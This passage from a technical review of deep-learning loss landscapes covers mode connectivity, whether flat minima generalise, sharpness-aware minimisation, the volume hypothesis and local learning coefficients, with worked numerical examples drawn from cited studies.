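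Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, studied the regions that these conditions define. They considered networks with one hidden layer of max(0, x) units and data that such a network can fit perfectly. If the network is wide enough, the zero-loss solutions that satisfy one optimiser's condition form a single connected region. Whether the regions of two optimisers overlap depends on the data and the strength of weight decay.

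Separately trained narrow networks can arrive at solutions that no low-loss path connects. Zhang and colleagues constructed a data set on which the zero-loss solutions of a network with two hidden units fall into separate pieces, like the two branches of the curve ab = 1. AdamW's solutions lie in one piece and Muon's in another, and the squared-error loss rises to at least ½ on every path between them.

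They found no such separation in small language models. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights on five text collections and matched pairs of models using the method of Theus and colleagues. On the straight line between two models trained with the same optimiser, the barrier was between 0.18 and 0.45. Replacing the line with two straight segments that meet at a learned middle point lowered the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06.

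A path of this kind also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, each with about 50 million weights. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along the path, but the stable rank of the weight matrices changed. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is low if a few singular values dominate. In one layer it rose steadily from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end, whereas it stayed roughly constant on paths between models trained with the same optimiser.

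AdamW and Muon therefore seem to reach different parts of one connected low-loss region, at least at this scale. But the middle point of the path is a full set of model weights that the researchers trained to have low loss, so the path is weaker evidence of similarity than a low barrier on a straight line would be. The theory also assumes that training converges, and language-model pretraining usually does not.

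Mixtures of the two kinds of model may be useful in themselves. Some points along the AdamW–Muon path had a lower loss than expected from the losses at its end points, when tested on text from a collection neither model had trained on.

### What a low barrier shows

If the barrier between two models is low after matching, they have equivalent versions whose mixtures also do well on the data used to measure the barrier. This rules out the idea that every training run ends in its own isolated pit, but the models may still work in different ways. In the very wide networks that Ito and colleagues studied, the average worked because it had room for both models' computations, which could in principle be quite different.

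The accuracy of mixtures near one end of the line is also hard to interpret. Kiss and colleagues matched the neurons of 50 pairs of ResNet-20 models at 16 times the normal width, then moved the first model's weights 10% of the way towards the second's. Accuracy on new images rose by about 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction did not produce this gain, so the second model's weights evidently contributed something useful. But when the mixture corrected one of the first model's mistakes, the second model's top answer was right only slightly more often than an unrelated third model's, so the gain did not come simply from the second model's answers carrying over. The gain does not rule out a barrier, because accuracy drops again towards the middle of the line.

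A high barrier is even weaker evidence that two models differ. The weight vectors (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) compute the same function even though the barrier between them is about 300, and in a large network nobody can check every symmetry. Researchers have still used barriers to infer whether models rely on the same features of the data (see "Can two models with the same loss behave differently?").

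## Do flat minima generalise better?

Weight vectors with equally low training loss can perform very differently on new data. Researchers have long hoped to tell which will do well from the shape of the landscape around them. The flat minima hypothesis is that SGD tends to reach flat minima and that flat minima have lower loss on new data. The first claim depends on the noise, as "What does the randomness of mini-batches do?" explains. The second is intuitively appealing because, if new data shift the loss surface sideways by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 at a minimum with curvature 1 and by 0.5 at one with curvature 100.

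Wu (2025) warns in *Implicit Bias/Regularization I* that this picture misleadingly suggests that sharp minima cannot generalise. In high dimensions, the loss surface for new data also differs from the training surface along the flat directions, in ways the training loss does not show.

### Description length and PAC-Bayes

One argument for flatness, developed by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, is that the weights at a flat minimum can be described in fewer bits, which leaves less room to store accidental details of the training data. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error (recounted by Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*). Rounding the weights within such a region barely raises the error. If the loss may rise by ε, a weight can be off by up to √(2ε/h), where h is the curvature of the loss along that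 weight. Raising the curvature from 1 to 100 makes this margin ten times smaller, so the weight takes about 3.3 more bits to store.

The other argument uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average loss of a random cloud of weight vectors. One chooses a distribution P before seeing the data, and afterwards a distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

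population loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P. Around a flat minimum, Q can be wide without raising the training loss. A wide Q is usually closer to P, which lowers the bound.

With simple choices of P and Q, the bound is far too loose to guarantee anything. Suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every weight, and all the trained weights equal 1. A cloud with standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.3 per weight to the divergence, and one with standard deviation 0.01 adds about 4.6. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, the square root is about 4.8 for the wide cloud and 6.8 for the narrow one, both above the maximum loss of 1. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a sharp minimum can have a high bound and still generalise well. Wu concludes that flatness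 is at most sufficient for good generalisation, and that whether it is sufficient depends on the architecture, the data and the measure of flatness.

### Batch size and test accuracy

The hypothesis became popular through Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, once with batches of 256 and once with batches of a tenth of the training data. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find in a small box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss. Four of the networks gave these results:

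| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.03% / 97.81% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% / 77.26% | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% / 87.26% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% / 57.81% | 12.8 / 422 |

Training accuracy was similar for both batch sizes, so the large-batch networks had not simply underfit the data. Even at the sharp minima, the loss rose steeply only within a subspace with about 5% of the dimensions.

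The link between flat minima and better generalisation is a correlation, and large batches also mean fewer steps for the same number of passes through the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) showed how much the number of steps matters. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-44 reached 92.83% accuracy with batches of 128 and 86.10% with batches of 4,096. Raising the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes increased the large-batch network's accuracy to 89.30%. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages over the batch, and computing these averages over groups of 128 images further increased accuracy to 90.50%. Training for as many steps as the small-batch run then increased it to 93.07%.

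The same changes narrowed the gap to at most 0.13 percentage points in all six of their main comparisons. They also found that accuracy could keep improving at a high learning rate long after the error on held-out images had levelled off. This may be why Keskar and colleagues still saw a gap when they trained until the loss stopped falling. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes a similar result on ImageNet, where raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, with a gradual warm-up, preserved accuracy for batches of up to 8,192.

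Training with large batches therefore does not inherently make a network generalise worse. This removes some of the original evidence for the flatness hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Hoffer and colleagues themselves suggested that the extra steps help because the weights need time to reach wide minima.

### Rescaling changes sharpness

Dinh and colleagues raised the more basic objection that one can change a network's sharpness without changing its function. In a layer of max(0, x) units, one can multiply the incoming weights by a positive number α and divide the outgoing weights by α. This divides the second derivatives with respect to the incoming weights by α² and multiplies those with respect to the outgoing weights by α².

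The same rescaling moves the two-weight network along its curve of minima without changing its predictions. Suppose network A is the two-weight network at (1, 1), where its sharpness is 2. Rescaling with α = 10 moves it to (0.1, 10), where its sharpness is 100.01. If network B has a sharpness of 50 and predicts worse than A, then A is flatter than B before the rescaling and sharper after it. Sharpness alone therefore cannot explain why A predicts better.

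Measuring the size of the low-loss region, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed, has the opposite problem. Dinh and colleagues proved that for networks of this kind the region has infinite volume around every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers, so all these minima count as equally flat. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.005 wherever ab is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip has an area of about 0.46 between a = 1 and a = 10, and gains another 0.46 each time a grows tenfold, so its total area is infinite.

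Very unbalanced weights may be rare in practice, so sharpness could still predict test loss among the solutions that training reaches. But ordinary training settings can distort comparisons of sharpness. In the landscape plots of Li, Xu and colleagues, turning on weight decay reversed which of two solutions looked sharper.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. At any minimum of the two-weight network, increasing both a and b by 1% increases the product ab by about 2%, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (4, ¼). For small perturbations, adaptive sharpness depends on a rescaled Hessian, in which the entry for weights i and j is multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight network, all four rescaled entries are 1 on the positive branch of minima, so the largest eigenvalue is always 2, whereas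 ordinary sharpness rises from 2 at (1, 1) to 16.06 at (4, ¼).

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, explain that this measure is also unaffected by the main rescalings in modern image networks and transformers. However, it still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. For a classifier with one weight w and loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), doubling w from 5 to 10 leaves the predicted class unchanged, but w² times the curvature falls from 0.166 to 0.0045. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after normalising the outputs.

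Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, use the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's predicted probabilities. Their measure is

S = tr(G⁻¹H)

where H is the Hessian and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Rescaling the weights changes G and H in matching ways, and the changes cancel.

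The cancellation can remove too much. With squared error, the usual Fisher matrix G equals the Hessian at a perfect fit. In the two-weight network, G has a zero eigenvalue along the curve of minima, so G⁻¹ does not exist. Leaving out the flat directions reduces S to the number of directions in which the loss curves, which is little help in predicting performance on new data. Ahmed and colleagues study cross-entropy and assume that G is invertible.

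The experiments also use only the diagonal of G, plus a small constant, so the measured values are only approximately independent of scaling. On handwritten digits, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased S from 388 to 71,656 and lowered test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.7%. But S stayed close to 500 times the ordinary sum of Hessian eigenvalues at all three batch sizes tested, so it added almost no information beyond that sum.

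On CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the sharpness measure S from 386,314 to 95,287, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 60.9%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a failure to converge. They also claim a PAC-Bayes bound that favours low S, but the formula they print gets smaller as S rises. Their work shows that sharpness can be defined independently of scaling, but it is weak evidence that S predicts generalisation.

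### Where the correlation fails or reverses

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings, whereas many studies of sharpness compare only a few networks. They tested how well more than 40 measures predicted generalisation. Several failed, but according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation on the study's two sets of small images.

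However, averages over many settings can hide failures. A measure that is always right in nine settings and always wrong in a tenth is right 90% of the time, but it cannot be a general explanation. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures in each setting separately and found that each had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

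Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the comparison to larger models, using adaptive sharpness. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, and BERT, a language model. In several cases, sharper models consistently made fewer errors on data from a different source than the training data. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, and many researchers expected flat minima to help most when the data change.

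Their explanation is that sharpness mainly tracks training settings such as the learning rate. A high learning rate prevents training from settling at sharp minima. Flat solutions therefore look better on tasks where a high rate happens to improve accuracy and worse on tasks where it reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result of Ahmed and colleagues fits this pattern.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports a similar reversal, using sharpness measures designed to be unaffected by layer-wise rescaling. Networks trained with weight decay or altered copies of the images often reached sharper minima than networks trained without either, yet did better on new data. Among the networks trained without either, flatter solutions had a smaller gap between training and test performance. Pooling the two groups can therefore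 hide or reverse this relationship.

Sharpness may partly reflect how precise a function the task requires. In one experiment on an artificial task, two classes were moved closer together, so that the boundary between them had to fit into a narrower gap. The networks became sharper even when they classified new points perfectly.

Sharpness is thus most informative for networks that share the same architecture, data and regularisation. Even there, researchers need to check that it isn't standing in for the learning rate. ("Can two models with the same loss behave differently?" covers its separate connection with forgetting in language models.)

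### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Training deliberately for flatness does often help. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed a method, SAM, that minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
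2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ at this new point.
4. Return to w and take the step w − ηg′.

In the two-weight network at (2, 0.6), the gradient is (0.12, 0.4). With ρ = 0.1, SAM's uphill move leads to about (2.029, 0.696), where the gradient is (0.286, 0.835). SAM applies this second gradient to the original weights, so with η = 0.1 it moves them to (1.971, 0.517), while an ordinary step would move them to (1.988, 0.560). The SAM step lowers a² − b² by 0.0205 and the ordinary step lowers it by 0.0015, so SAM moves towards a flatter minimum, where the weights are more equal.

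SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Foret and colleagues reported better accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks, including some record results. SAM was also about as robust to wrong training labels as the best methods designed for that problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite evidence that it is particularly useful for vision transformers.

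### Why SAM helps

These gains don't prove that flatness is the cause. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM, too, often led to sharper minima than ordinary training while improving predictions. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three situations in two-layer networks with max(0, x) units. In one, flatness guarantees good generalisation. In another, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data, and so does SAM. In the third, such solutions also exist, but SAM finds ones that generalise, so its success there must depend on something other than flatness.

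Wu gives an example of a flat solution that fails to generalise. Each input is a list of 100 entries, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. A network can memorise the training examples with one hidden unit for each. The unit's input weights form a vector of length 1 pointing towards its example, and its bias is −5. Its own example gives 10 before the bias and 5 after it. Other random inputs typically give about 1 or −1 before the bias, so the unit almost always outputs zero for them. An output weight of 0.2 or −0.2 then turns the 5 into the correct answer for the unit's own example.

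This network fits the training data but outputs zero for nearly every new input. After a suitable rescaling of each unit, the sum of its Hessian eigenvalues is about 20, the lowest possible for a network of this kind that fits the data perfectly. In an experiment that Wu shows, SAM found flatter solutions that generalised worse. However, flatness does guarantee good predictions, given enough data, if the network has no biases and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. In that case, a small sum of eigenvalues forces the weights to be small, which limits how complicated the function can be.

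*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) compares SGD, random perturbations and SAM using the kind of calculation that gives the 2/η limit. For example, in a simplified SAM whose uphill move is ρ times the gradient, a minimum with curvature h is stable only when h(1 + ρh) is below 2/η. With η = ρ = 0.1, ordinary gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 20, but this version of SAM is stable only up to 10.

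Chang and Khanna add a measure they call coherence, which combines the geometry of the data with how similar different examples' gradients are. They use it to explain why, in two-layer networks, these methods favour certain solutions, including simpler ones.

In Wu's memorising network, different units respond to different examples, so the examples' gradients are at right angles. With 100 training examples, the sharpness of the average loss is about 0.2, and full-batch gradient descent is stable there at any learning rate below about 10. But each example's loss has a curvature of about 20 along its gradient, so SGD with a batch size of one is stable only below about 0.1. If all the gradients pointed the same way, the two limits would be equal. Small batches can therefore remove a large stability advantage that memorised solutions have under full-batch training.

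## Does SGD select good solutions, or do good solutions fill most of the space?

The volume hypothesis is that, among the weight vectors that fit the training data, those that generalise to new data occupy far more of weight space than those that don't, so almost any search will find one that generalises. It attributes generalisation to the architecture, whereas explanations based on noise or stability attribute it to the training procedure. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* after training networks by random guessing.

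Good solutions could fill more space because simple rules leave many weights free. Suppose a model has 20 switches. A rule that depends on five of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings compute it. If memorising the answers requires all 20 to be in particular positions, only one setting does that. This difference exists before training begins, unlike the simplicity bias described in "Why does training progress in stages?"

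Whether the preference is strong enough depends on the amount of data. Suppose randomly drawn weights compute the right function with probability p. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction r of all inputs gets n independent training examples right with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ. Among random weight vectors that fit all the examples, the expected share with an error rate above r is therefore at most

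(1 − r)ⁿ / p

If p is 10⁻²⁰ and r is 5%, this share is below 0.6% with 1,000 examples. With 500 examples, the formula gives a number far above 1, which puts no limit on the share.

Some early evidence came from comparing optimisers. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model. But each method could have its own helpful bias, so a proper test has to compare SGD with random sampling.

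### A million runs of SGD

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated two networks as the same function if all 100 answers matched. About 10³⁰ sets of answers are possible.

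They trained the network a million times with SGD, stopping each run once it classified every training image correctly. For comparison, they needed random weight vectors that also fit the training data. Drawing such vectors is a form of Bayesian sampling, in which the prior is the distribution of initial weights and any vector that doesn't fit the data is discarded. Drawing weights at random until some fit all 10,000 images would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a formula that describes random networks in the limit of infinite width.

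The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each method's results, and their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that a function that fills a large volume of weight space also tends to have a large basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. SGD would then often find such functions without exploring the whole landscape.

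Part of this impressive match has a simple cause. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole set of answers is roughly the product of the probabilities for each image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will then assign similar probabilities to most functions. The infinite-width formula also only approximates the network that SGD trained.

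The agreement broke down with 20% of the training labels randomised. SGD's average error rose to 13.4%, against 5.80% for the Bayesian samples. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the SGD runs.

Training settings mattered even with clean labels. With Adam and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 more than doubled the error, from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues still call such differences second-order, which is reasonable when the question is why networks do so much better than the 50% error of random guessing.

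### Training by guessing

Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by guessing the weights. They used LeNet, a small image network, with more than 10,000 weights and only 2 to 32 training images from two classes. They repeatedly drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network classified all the training images correctly. The training sets had to be this small because, if a network's answers were coin flips, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses on average.

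The guessed networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with SGD. The same architecture could also fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so an inability to overfit doesn't explain the guessed networks' accuracy.

However, the researchers compared only networks with similar training loss, after correcting for the size of the weights. Chiang acknowledges in slides for a talk on the study that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

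Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the starting weights had also put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large too. By the time the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and the gradient are tiny, so SGD practically stops. The boundary between the classes then stays close to some of the training images.

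They repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Smaller weights did not improve guessing, because in this kind of network the overall scale of a layer's weights does not affect the predicted class.

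They also started SGD from randomly guessed networks that already fit the training data, and almost all of them improved on new images. So, at least with 16 training examples, SGD finds much better solutions than random guessing typically does.

### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Wider networks did better with SGD, but guessing gave about the same accuracy at every width, so Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to SGD. Adding layers consistently made guessing worse, and made SGD worse or no better. They attribute this effect to the architecture because it does not depend on gradient descent.

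In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where a model must recover a matrix from incomplete information by writing it as a product of other matrices. They proved that as the factors get wider, a random solution that fits the data ends up no better than chance on the rest. Gradient descent does better in the same setting. They also proved that greater depth helps random fitting. When the target has rank one and the model has no nonlinear functions, the probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the depth.

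A small example shows why width and depth can have opposite effects. Suppose the top row of a 2 × 2 matrix is (2, 4) and the bottom row is (3, ?). If the matrix has rank one, the missing entry must be 6. In a product of two very wide random matrices, every entry is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become almost independent, so the three known entries give almost no information about the fourth. In a product of many random matrices, one singular value tends to dominate the others, so the result is close to rank one and the missing entry is likely to be near 6.

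Depth therefore helps here because random deep products resemble the target. Peleg and Hein may have found the opposite because their images lack the kind of structure that random deep networks tend to have.

### Small explanations inside large networks

Random fitting can still work in a wide network if there is enough data. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) assume that some small network with w units per layer and d layers explains the data. They draw weights at random for a network with W units per layer and D layers, and keep only the draws that fit the training examples almost exactly.

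The large network computes the right function if w units in each layer copy the small network and ignore the other units. This restricts the roughly wW weights leading into those w units in each layer. The other weights, close to W² per layer when W is much larger than w, can take any value in the allowed range because the output does not depend on the units they feed. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10 layers, copying the small network restricts about 100,000 of the 10 million weights.

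If each restricted weight has a chance of 1/q of falling in its acceptable range, then −ln p is about wWD ln q. Putting this into the formula (1 − r)ⁿ/p gives an error rate of roughly wWD ln q divided by n. Small errors in the weights can also grow from layer to layer, so the acceptable ranges are narrower if the small network is deep. The bound that Madhow and Wang prove is therefore proportional to

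wdWD / n

apart from logarithms and constants. Earlier proofs for deep networks required weights from a discrete set of values, such as −1 and 1.

This bound is compatible with the failure in wide matrix factorisation, where Alexander and colleagues keep the amount of data fixed while the width grows. The bound becomes useless if W grows and n does not.

Wrong labels weaken the guarantee considerably. Madhow and Wang's second bound, which covers that case, includes a term proportional to W times the share of wrong labels. If W is 1,000 and 1% of the labels are wrong, that product is already 10, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

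### What happens with more data

The experiments with guessing used at most 32 examples, whereas Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used 600. They studied small image networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. A network with 75,958 such weights has a finite number of possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings, although there are far too many to check one by one.

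They estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which works as follows:

1. Flip a few random weights and measure the network's training and test accuracy.
2. Compare the current estimates of how many settings have the old and new pairs of accuracies. Always accept a move to a rarer pair, and accept a move to a commoner pair with a probability equal to the ratio of the two counts.
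3. Increase the estimate for the pair where the network ends up, so that future moves there become less likely.

When the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are close to the relative counts. The researchers could then read off the most common test accuracy among the settings with perfect training accuracy, which is what random fitting would almost always give. They compared it with gradient-based training using Adam. These are the results for their basic network with full-batch training, along with the ratio of the two error rates:

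| Data set | Training images | Random fit | Gradient training | Gap in points | Random error ÷ gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
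| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The researchers compared three networks on both data sets, using full batches and mini-batches, giving 12 gaps at each training-set size. All 12 were smaller with 600 images than with 30, though four grew again between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows.

That conclusion depends partly on measuring gradient training's advantage in percentage points, which has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On the handwritten digits, the ratio of random fits' errors to gradient training's errors rose from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600. On the clothing images the ratio fell, so the advantage shrank by both measures.

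Pakman and colleagues also discuss *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2026), which used larger training sets and a sampling method from molecular dynamics. In many of its models, the most common solutions with low training loss did at least as well on new data as those found by carefully tuned SGD. In one case the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

The studies are fairly consistent if architecture and optimiser both matter. The architecture makes randomly chosen weights that fit the training data perform much better than chance, and more data r
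ule out a larger share of the bad fits. Gradient training improves on these random fits, by a very large margin with a few dozen examples and by at least 5.4 percentage points in every comparison with 600 images. Nobody has made such a direct count for networks of practical size, so it is uncertain whether the improvement would eventually vanish.

### Measuring degeneracy

Large networks have too many weights for anyone to estimate what share of the whole space each kind of solution fills. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead describes the volume near a particular solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight vectors whose loss is at most ε above the solution's. As ε shrinks, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

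V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A lower LLC means the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the solution is more degenerate.

On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂² is below ε inside a circle of area πε, so its LLC is 1. The trough-shaped loss w₁² is below ε in a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, so its LLC is ½. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the circle's area shrinks by a factor of 100, from about 0.03 to 0.0003, while the strip's area shrinks by a factor of only 10, from about 0.4 to 0.04.

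Each direction in which the loss curves quadratically adds ½ to the LLC, however strong the curvature, and a direction in which the loss is constant adds nothing. A single weight with loss w⁴ has an LLC of ¼, because the loss is below ε in an interval of width 2ε^(1/4).

Unlike sharpness, the LLC stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function. In the two-weight network, it is therefore ½ at every minimum on the curve ab = 1.

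### Trading loss against degeneracy

Bayesian sampling gives a weight vector with training loss L a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and the loss is a negative log-probability. Weight vectors whose loss is more than about 1/n above a solution's contribute little. The relevant volume around the solution is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The probability of the whole region is roughly e^(−nL) n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is the free energy:

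F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Bayesian sampling is most likely to land in the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 lower than solution B, but an LLC 20 higher. At n = 100,000 examples, A's lower loss lowers its free energy by 100 units relative to B's, but its higher LLC raises it by 230, so B is more probable. At a million examples, the lower loss lowers it by 1,000 units and the higher LLC raises it by 276, so A is more probable. The two effects cancel near n = 250,000, where both are about 249 units. With little data, a more degenerate solution can therefore be more probable even if it fits somewhat worse.

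The switch comes from adding examples, not from training longer, because n in the formula counts examples and stays constant while SGD trains on a fixed data set. To apply the result to SGD, one would need to show that SGD visits regions with probabilities close to the Bayesian ones.

Bayesian sampling can draw from anywhere in weight space, but an SGD run follows a single path and may never cross the barrier to the region with the lowest free energy. SGD's noise also varies across weight space, so even its long-run distribution generally differs from the Bayesian one.

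The LLC also doesn't explain some of SGD's known biases, such as the drift towards equal weights under label noise. It is the same along the whole curve ab = 1, so the term λ ln n can't account for this drift. The free-energy formula leaves out terms that don't grow with n, and those can depend on curvature.

### Estimating the LLC during training

The usual estimator comes from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It adds noise to gradient steps so that the weights wander around a trained weight vector w*, with a spring-like force that pulls them back. The estimate is

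λ̂ = nβ (average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

where β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and is often 1/ln n.

For a loss ½hx², the average extra loss without the spring is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ is ½ for any positive curvature h, as it should be. A spring of strength γ changes the result to

λ̂ = ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

The true contribution is ½ for both a direction with curvature 10 and one with curvature 0.01. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, however, the estimates are 0.495 for the first and only 0.045 for the second. Lowering γ to 1 raises the second estimate to about 0.45. A step size that is too large causes further errors in sharp directions. Because the estimates depend on how the researcher sets the sampler, comparisons between models measured with identical settings are more reliable than absolute values.

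*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. The other learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The researchers used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide each run into stages, then checked whether the models' behaviour and internal structure changed in the same periods.

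The language model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, then learned longer common phrases. In the next two stages it developed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it there. The LLC rose in most stages, as one would expect if the model was acquiring more complicated structure. But it dipped slightly when the induction circuit began to develop, and in the regression model it fell during two later stages.

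These changes in the LLC are useful for detecting stages that the loss curve barely shows, but they don't establish that free energy drives the changes. A rise in the LLC with falling loss resembles the trade between solutions A and B, but n, the number of training examples in the theory, does not increase in the same way during a run. The theory also describes minima, while weights in the middle of training are usually still moving downhill. And both transformers were tiny compared with current language models.

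### The chance of guessing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate volume more directly in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a trained model, move its weights in a random direction, and measure the distance R at which its behaviour has changed by more than a set amount, which marks the edge of the region. If every straight line from the trained weights crosses that edge only once, the region's volume is proportional to the average of R^N over all directions, where N is the number of weights. They convert this volume into the probability that random weights would land in the region.

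For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability of getting the model's behaviour by chance fell as training progressed. These probabilities are extremely small. If each weight independently had a one-in-ten chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them were acceptable would be 10^(−31,000,000).

The estimate is usually too low because the few directions in which R is longest can dominate the average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. With only 1,000 weights, a direction in which R is 10% longer counts about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times as much. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by using gradient information from the optimiser to sample promising directions more often, but they cannot be sure they have found the most important ones.

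The volume hypothesis is about the ratio between good and bad solutions, so a tiny probability is not evidence against it. If solutions that generalise had a total probability of 10^(−31,000,000) and those that don't had 10^(−32,000,000), practically every random fit would generalise. Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks with poor results on new data had smaller surrounding regions than networks that generalised well.

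This supports the hypothesis, but the total space that good regions fill depends on their number as well as their size. If each good region were a million times larger than each bad one, but bad regions were a billion times more numerous, the bad ones would fill a thousand times more space. Counting arguments about a model's aims face the same difficulty (see "Can the landscape tell us which aims a model will acquire?").

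## Can two models with the same loss behave differently?

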